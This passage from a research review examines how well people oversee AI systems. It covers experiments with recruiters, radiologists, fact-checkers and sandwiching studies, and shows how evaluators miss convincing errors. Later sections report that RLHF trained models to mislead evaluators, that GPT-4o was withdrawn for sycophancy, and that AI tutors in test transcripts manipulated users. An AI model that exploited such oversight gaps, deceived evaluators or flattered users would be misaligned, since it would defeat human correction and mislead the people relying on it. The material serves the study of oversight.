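Court and hiring records show how people treated one algorithm, usually a simple one. To learn how oversight changes as systems improve, researchers have to give people systems of different quality, or at least measure how accurate the person and the system are separately.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua, whose model predicts that better AI can make joint decisions worse, tested this prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, and asked recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

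Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to receive perfect advice, advice that was right about 85% of the time, advice that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Dell'Acqua also told recruiters roughly how accurate their system was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the system, learning after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback.

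Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 for those with the 85% system and about 20 for those with no AI. So the weaker system made people work longer than they would have alone, perhaps because they were checking it, while the better system made little difference. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the two systems.

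The group with the 75% system also made correct decisions one percentage point more often than the group with the 85% system, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Dell'Acqua's other measure of accuracy was a ten-point scale that gave confident right answers the highest scores and confident wrong answers the lowest. On that scale, the group with the 75% system scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

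Experience helped only with the weaker system. Recruiters who said they had a lot of experience improved by 11 points with perfect advice, while the others improved by 17. Dell'Acqua attributes the gap to experienced recruiters being more inclined to think for themselves, which is a disadvantage when the advice is never wrong.

### Too much trust or too little?

Collins (2024), in the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, disputes the common use of this experiment as proof that good AI makes people careless, and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. By Collins's reading of the estimates, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the stronger one. On these figures, recruiters with the stronger system did slightly better than recruiters with no AI, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says they made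 worse decisions.

Collins gives the most weight to the comparison with the system alone. If the recruiters had accepted everything the stronger system recommended, they would have been right 85% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Collins concludes that the recruiters deferred to the system too little, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

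Dell'Acqua also reports how often recruiters followed the advice. Together with the accuracy figures, this gives a rough breakdown for every 100 applications:

| Advice | Recommendations rejected | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% accurate | 47 | 24 of 25 | 23 of 75 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 26 | 8 of 15 | 18 of 85 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 15 | none to reject | 15 of 100 | 84.8% |

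These numbers come from regression averages and can only be approximate. It's hard to believe that people who were 72% accurate alone caught 24 of 25 errors. But the breakdown shows how the same data can support complaints of both too much trust and too little. Recruiters let through about half of the stronger system's errors and also rejected about a fifth of its correct recommendations, because they were poor at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. To improve on a system that was 85% accurate, they needed to be 5.7 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but they were only about 2.5 times as likely.

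Collins's point is clearest in the results for perfect advice. Recruiters who had read that their system was more than 99% accurate still overruled it 15% of the time, and ended up about as accurate as the 85% accurate system would have been on its own.

Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect systems would replicate. Collins notes that recruiters read that the stronger system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", and suspects that this wording mattered more than the percentages. The practice round can't have helped recruiters much to tell the systems apart, since the expected number of correct recommendations in eight applications was about seven for one system and six for the other. Collins is more confident in the finding on time and effort, which seems right because the difference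 in time was large.

### The average over many experiments

Recruiters are not unusual in making a better system less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, so a g of 0.5 is a gap of half a standard deviation.

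People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always copying its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

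In a decision task, automation bias alone cannot produce the loss of 0.54, because a pair does worse than the AI only if the person overrules the AI when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong. Where the person was better than the AI, automation bias could have lowered their performance below its unaided level, but on average these people improved. The results varied widely, so individual experiments may still contain a lot of automation bias.

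This comparison is limited because the tasks on which AI does better may differ from the others in many ways. Dell'Acqua's experiment avoids this problem by giving people systems of different quality for the same task. The meta-analysis is also dated, since its experiments all appeared before July 2023 and most used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers.

The same researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of studies on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. In the October 2026 run, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two would have done better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). People gained more over working alone when the AI was better at the task than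 they were. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers treat both comparisons as exploratory.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the October run measured how well the AI did alone. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether a person who did better with AI was overseeing it well or making its results worse. *AutoAnalysis* also leaves out preprints, so most of its experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

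### Radiologists who gained nothing on average

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

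The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Its estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologists had been unsure themselves and hurt when they had been confident. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, did help the radiologists.

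Reduced effort is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it. Agarwal and colleagues instead find that radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's estimate with their own reading. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same image. Amin and colleagues build this second mistake into their model. Suppose pneumonia is 50% likely before the X-ray, and a shadow on the image raises that to 75%. If the radiologist and the AI both arrive at 75% because of that shadow, the probability is still 75%. A radiologist who counts the two estimates as separate pieces of evidence will arrive at 90%.

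The paper proves that giving the AI too little weight could not by itself make people worse off, since even an underweighted estimate moves them in the right direction. The harm came from double counting, which could persist with much better AI because it depends on how much the two sources overlap and whether people notice.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalysed data from 159 of the radiologists to test choosing among these three options case by case. With no cost assigned to radiologists' time, this raised the average score by about 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the paper's best fixed policy. As the assigned cost rose, using the AI alone became the best choice. Pranav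 Rajpurkar, who worked on the original experiment, later argued for separate roles in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the editorial, quotes Rajpurkar as saying that medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

The problem is harder to identify in ordinary clinical work. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off, which could mean that they learned when to trust it or that they became complacent. After radiologists overruled the AI to diagnose a clot, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of later scans taken within 30 days. Many of the overrides may have been mistakes, but treatment can also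 dissolve a clot within weeks.

### Misplaced confidence and reduced effort

When people fail to benefit from a better system, they may distrust it, overrate themselves or not try hard enough. Agarwal and colleagues could separate these causes in their fact-checking experiment. About 1,500 people each judged 30 statements with GPT-4o's estimates and a Google search link. Another 2,000 people judged statements under several arrangements, including one without the AI's estimates.

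People did worst relative to the AI when it was most confident. They would have scored higher by following the AI whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. But when the AI was completely unsure and would have been right half the time, people were right 62% of the time.

The researchers describe how people combine two estimates with a simple formula. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and

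log-odds of final answer = b × (log-odds of AI's estimate) + c × (log-odds of own estimate).

If the two estimates are independent and the possible answers are equally common, b and c should both be 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and c = 0.87, so they greatly underweighted the AI's evidence and weighted their own about right. The fact-checkers had b = 0.8 and c = 1.6, so they gave the AI's evidence fairly close to the right weight but greatly overweighted their own.

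Both patterns can lead to the same wrong decision, so counting overrides alone cannot show which one caused it. Suppose your own evidence makes a claim 75% likely to be true and the AI's makes it 20% likely. The correct combined figure is about 43%, so you should call the claim false. The radiologists' weights would give 64% and the fact-checkers' weights 66%, so with either you would call it true.

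The difference matters more as AI improves. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that a patient is healthy, with good reason, and a doctor is 90% sure that the patient is ill. A doctor with the radiologists' weights would narrowly overrule the AI. A doctor with the fact-checkers' weights would overrate their own evidence but still take the AI's near-certainty seriously enough to accept its answer. This assumes that the weights stay fixed as people gain experience with a better system, which nobody has established.

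Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Reduced effort mattered less than overconfidence. People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it was completely unsure about, but this made little difference to their accuracy. On statements the AI rated as probably false, the chance that their own evidence alone would give the right answer fell by about 2.7 percentage points.

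So people did slack off, but this was mostly harmless because they did it where the AI was confident. The AI's estimates were calibrated, meaning that statements rated 90% likely to be true were true about 90% of the time. An overseer of a real system may have no such guarantee, and the result might be different with an AI that is confidently wrong about something important.

When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9% if people saw the AI's estimates and 74.7% if they didn't. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the work rather than from people and the AI working on the same case.

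### Physicians with language models

A physician who consults a language model can ask it questions, rather than just receiving a number. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

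These physicians didn't get the full benefit of a better system, but we can't tell how much of that was due to distrust. The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians had to write their own, so some physicians may never have seen the answer that would have helped them.

A later trial by the same group had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians cases and asked them to decide how to manage each patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without and about as high as GPT-4 alone. The scores don't show whether the physicians oversaw GPT-4 well or simply adopted most of its suggestions.

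OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing what happens as models improve. Physicians wrote ideal replies to people's health questions, and some of them started from replies that models had written. These physicians measurably improved on the replies of models from September 2024, but not on those of models from April 2025. The scoring used checklists of what a good reply should contain, so this is better evidence about physicians' ability to improve an answer than about their ability to spot a dangerous one.

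Agarwal and colleagues projected their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, rather than measuring them in a trial. By the same method, people working with GPT-4o would decide 45.5% of the statements, over three times the projected share for people working with Sol.

People can still have knowledge that a stronger system lacks. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. The researchers pooled separate diagnoses, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule the AI. This suggests that the losses in the other experiments come partly from having one person combine the evidence, and that people may contribute something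 useful even when they judge the AI's answers poorly.

### What planted errors leave out

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 85% system rejected more than two right recommendations for every wrong one. More scepticism would have lowered their accuracy further if it had led to more overrides of the same quality. Yet if Dell'Acqua had planted errors and reported only how many the recruiters caught, the obvious conclusion would have been that they needed to be more sceptical. Researchers can tell whether overrides lower accuracy only if they also measure the false alarm rate and how accurate the system is on its own.

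Varying a system's quality may also vary how hard its errors are to catch, because a better system tends to eliminate the easy errors first. Dell'Acqua's recruiters read that their system's mistakes were on candidates who were "close calls". The apparent fall in detection, from nearly all of the weaker system's errors to about half of the stronger one's, may therefore be partly due to harder errors rather than less effort. Experimenters who plant errors will miss this effect unless they make the errors harder as the system's supposed quality rises.

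The competence gaps in these experiments are still fairly small. The 85% system was about 13 points more accurate than the recruiters, and GPT-4o was about four points more accurate than the fact-checkers. Both systems made errors often enough for researchers to count them. If a system made only one error in a thousand decisions, the 5,184 decisions in Dell'Acqua's main analysis would have included about five errors. Researchers would then have to plant errors again, preferably copies of mistakes the system has made.

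## Experiments in which people judge answers from a stronger model

AI safety researchers can also create a large competence gap by recruiting people who know little about the subject. GPT-4 could not replace a surgeon, but it could answer questions about surgery far better than most freelance writers could. Researchers can therefore ask non-experts to judge a model's answers, then check those judgments against answers that experts have confirmed. The non-experts face roughly the problem that everyone would face with an AI that outperforms all the experts.

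### The model in the middle

Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model by any method that doesn't involve the experts, who only mark the results. A method that works under these conditions might also work later, when no one can mark the results.

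*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it all. On both tasks, people with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

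This result is hopeful, because people working with a better system usually give less accurate answers than the system does alone. But the result for each task rests on only four people. Bowman and colleagues hired five per task and excluded the best one, who had scored over 80% alone and beaten the model. The exclusion made sense, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model.

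### Answering what you already know

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) obtained the transcripts and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam results: people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. People did not typically reach the right answer by questioning the model carefully. Those who got a question right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who got it wrong (5.6), and accuracy was highest when people had sent none.

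The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. But the suggested strategy could produce gains of about the right size. Suppose someone knows the answer to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 65% of the time whether or not the person knows. Together they score 75.5%, about 10 points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy adds only 0.3 points. It still catches 30% of the model's errors, but only if the better model keeps making mistakes about things ordinary people know, and those mistakes are probably among the first to disappear as models improve.

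The story questions need a different explanation, because nobody knew those answers beforehand, and the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. People may have used the model to find the relevant passages and then read them themselves. If so, they did better because they could check the answers, and checking could still help with a much better model.

### Cross-examining the model

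Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few people could answer from memory, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, each with two possible answers. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants gave their own answer, questioned the model and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The instructions recommended questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for specific facts first.

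The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that people were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by copying its original answers.

In the published counts, people ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. The overall score implies that they also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions it had got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but by the break-even rule they needed to be three times as likely to match the model's accuracy.

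Even the 37.5% overstates people's ability to catch the model's mistakes. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the right answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other. The participant with the most successful questioning strategy mainly gave the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer, and newer models often reconsider without prompting.

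Half of the participants had first read arguments that the model wrote for each of the two answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate. They moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may simply have made them more cautious. That caution did little harm here, but it would do more with a model that was right 99% of the time.

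### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Seven minutes with a chatbot is too short to be a good test of what a determined overseer can do. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers for their main experiment, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. About half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

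This set-up resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In this set-up, GPT-4 argued for its own answer, whereas some other researchers assign models to argue for wrong answers.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People given a list of suggested lines of research scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, so hours of research did no better than copying GPT-4's answers. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

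People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Many participants took a lack of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote of a medical question that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

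It can be reasonable to become slightly more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none, because this is some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer should rise to about 80% after finding no contradiction and fall to 33% after finding one. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%, but in the experiment, confidence in wrong answers rose. Participants seem to have treated finding no contradiction as much stronger evidence than it was. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and for some of them people may have found misleading web pages.

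Participants in the second wave could earn $15 for each right answer, but they still became more confident in wrong ones. One participant, unable to resolve a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That was sensible for someone who knew the AI was usually right and couldn't check its answer.

Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who had web search but no AI. These people also scored 73% on average, but their individual scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This is only a hint, because the group was small and not part of the random assignment, but it fits the idea that seeing an AI's answer brings people's accuracy closer to the AI's, which helps weak researchers and holds back the few who could have corrected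 it.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

People who can't improve a system's answers in general might still improve its low-confidence answers. In *confidence-based routing*, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on fact-checking, which AI developers already pay people to do.

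The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim in a sentence and give a verdict. It checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the model's confidence. Specially trained raters supplied the correct verdicts.

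The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when several of them voted on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain from routing is the share of cases that people decide, multiplied by their advantage over the AI on those cases. Here people decided 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points better than the AI on them, so the gain was 1.6 points. Both numbers are likely to fall as the AI improves. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 1.6 points may be slightly too high.

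Routing also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that more than half of them, about 125, were on sentences it decided without a person. Routing is a good choice if the aim is average accuracy and the errors are similarly harmful, but a poor one if the most damaging errors are those the AI makes confidently.

### Evidence without the verdict

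Jain and colleagues next asked what people should see when they decide the difficult cases. They compared unaided people with people who saw one of nine selections from the AI's work, each with a warning that it could be misleading. The table gives three of the ten conditions. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 sentences |
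| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw only the search results and quotations improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but they did much worse than they would have alone when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance. People who saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts didn't overrely, but they didn't benefit either, and may have ignored the long text.

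The AI was less accurate than people on these sentences, so this is overreliance on a weaker system and may not be the best guide to what a stronger one should show people. If the rates in the table stayed the same at every level of reliability, showing the verdict would produce more right answers than showing only the evidence if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be right more often than people using either display. Hiding a very reliable AI's verdict could still be worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm, because people catch more of them that way.

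Money had less effect here than in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where higher pay reduced overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI, these people did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI got wrong. With the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they overrelied as much as before. Every kind of assistance also increased the time people spent on each sentence, so they weren't simply copying the verdict to save time. Mistakes are easier to see in a maze, where a wrong route hits a wall, than in a fact-check, which can look sound to a careful reader even when it is wrong.

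In another round, people voted on each sentence after seeing only the AI's evidence. Letting them decide the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because earlier participants could join.

Later, when the pool of workers had more experience, their unaided individual accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer helped them, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy with people who saw nothing from the AI. A display that does no harm to novices can therefore lower the accuracy of more skilled people, because more of their initial judgements are correct and could be changed to wrong ones.

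### Questions on which people had little to add

Fact-checking suits routing because people can search the web and the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a broader test, with 1,586 questions that included science, logic puzzles, long stories and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving their users. On the 952 questions that the researchers kept for testing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of crowd workers was right 49.9% of the time.

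Routing raised the AI's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish that from no gain. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. It was useless on the deception transcripts, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Yet people could help most on these transcripts. In one set, people noticed when an assistant was manipulating a user into finding someone's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Choosing cases for people to review by the type of threat might therefore work better than choosing them by the AI's confidence, but the researchers found this pattern in a small number of transcripts and haven't tested it on new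 ones.

They also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass on only the parts it was unsure about. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on every deception transcript in the test. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who sees only the parts an AI selects can answer each one correctly and still miss the problem.

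### Is "overreliance" the right word?

In another condition, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on 122 of the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI got right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* treats the difference between these gains as evidence of overreliance, and adds that people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

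A rate of 61% is high if overreliance means accepting a wrong output. Jain and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which people overrely only if they do worse on the AI's errors than they would have done alone. By that definition, participants who saw reasoning and verdicts overrelied, but those who saw GPT-5-mini's two answers did not, since they did no worse on its errors than unaided people.

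The contrast itself proves little, because good advice should raise accuracy more when it is right than when it is wrong, even if people use it perfectly. If everyone had rejected the AI's wrong suggestions and then done as well as the people who actually rejected them, accuracy on those questions would have risen only from about 25% to 29%, because most of these people didn't know the answer with or without the AI. "Overreliance" therefore describes what people did, but the term is misleading if it implies that more scepticism would have fixed most of the errors.

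The average hides some harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, both of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and most people with the AI's help answered incorrectly while most unaided people answered correctly. Eight of these questions required looking up facts. Each majority came from only about three people, so some of the reversals must be due to chance, but a tempting wrong answer probably stopped some people from doing a search they could have done successfully.

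The model's wrong answers probably also misled participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Participants were right on 37.5% of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

### From crowd workers to experts

All of these experiments used models well behind the leading systems of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and GPT-5-mini is a small model. The models were wrong on between 12% and 31% of the questions, often enough that people were sometimes right to be suspicious. The exact scores are therefore outdated estimates of how people would do with today's systems. The reasons people failed will probably stay relevant for longer, because a better model's mistakes will usually be rarer and harder for a non-expert to check.

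The choice of participants is a more difficult problem, because many overseers of advanced AI will be engineers, doctors or scientists with years of training. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* acknowledges that experts might produce very different results. Jain and colleagues' workers changed noticeably with practice alone. A surgeon who doubts an AI's advice about an operation knows which claims matter and whom to ask, whereas a freelancer with 20 minutes may not know what to search for. These experiments probably underestimate how well experts would oversee a system that is about as good as they are.

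These experiments are a better guide to what happens when the system is much more capable than even the experts. A mathematician reading an AI's proof in an unfamiliar field may be in much the same position as the freelancer reading about surgery, and may also accept the proof after failing to find a mistake. The comparison doesn't hold if a computer can check the proof. It also doesn't hold for long projects, because the people in these experiments judged single answers or short transcripts, while an engineer may have to review weeks of an AI agent's work.

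Researchers can also use weaker AI models as the overseers, which makes the capability gap easy to vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests by Engels and colleagues in four oversight games, where every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. This supports the expectation that oversight gets harder as the gap widens, but weak models may be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they followed a debate. Weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some became less accurate.

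Sandwiching will become harder to use as AI improves. Jain and colleagues expect that researchers will struggle to get correct answers from experts to measure oversight against. To test how well surgeons oversee an AI that is better than any surgeon, researchers would need someone better than the AI to mark the answers. They could instead use problems whose answers a computer can verify, but then the overseer could use the computer too.

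## Experiments in which wrong answers are made to look right

Unlike the failures in the flight simulators, a language model's errors can be adapted to the person checking them, because developers train many of these models on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the training rewards those answers as well.

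### How approval selects errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 700 are right. Of the 300 wrong ones, 100 are convincing and 200 are clumsy. Reviewers approve 90% of right answers, 80% of convincing wrong ones and 20% of clumsy wrong ones. The developer discards the answers they reject, then has new reviewers with the same approval rates check the rest.

| Stage | Answers left | Share that are right | Share of errors that are convincing | Share of errors a reviewer would reject |
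| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000 | 70% | 33% | 60% |
| After one round | 750 | 84% | 67% | 40% |
| After two rounds | 639 | 89% | 89% | 27% |

The reviewers are as careful at the end as at the start, but their detection rate has more than halved because most of the clumsy errors are gone. An experimenter who tested them by planting clumsy errors would conclude that they catch 80% of errors.

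Selection does more good than harm in this example. Errors fall from 30% of answers to 11%, and convincing errors stay at about 10%. RLHF makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people approved, rather than discarding the ones they rejected. It could do real damage if it taught the model to make convincing errors it wouldn't otherwise have made.

### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

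*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody instructs the model to mislead. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own tests.

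The researchers trained the story model once on ratings of similar arguments and once on the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
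| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. After the first kind of story training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Reduced effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the stories, the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently, and evaluators found its invented evidence more believable.

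When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being right, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness.

This experiment is dated, since its models had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The evaluators were also in a hurry, and the programming result rests on ten students and is only just statistically significant. We shouldn't expect a leading model of late 2026 to raise approval of its errors by the same 18 to 24 points. But the incentive remains wherever developers train on approval, and it has affected at least one widely used product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.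 It also cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that match what the user already believes.

### One adviser with an assigned answer

Researchers can also study convincing errors by having an adviser argue for wrong answers. In a *consultancy* experiment, the adviser argues for an answer that the experimenter has assigned, which is wrong half the time. A judge questions the adviser and then decides whether the answer is right.

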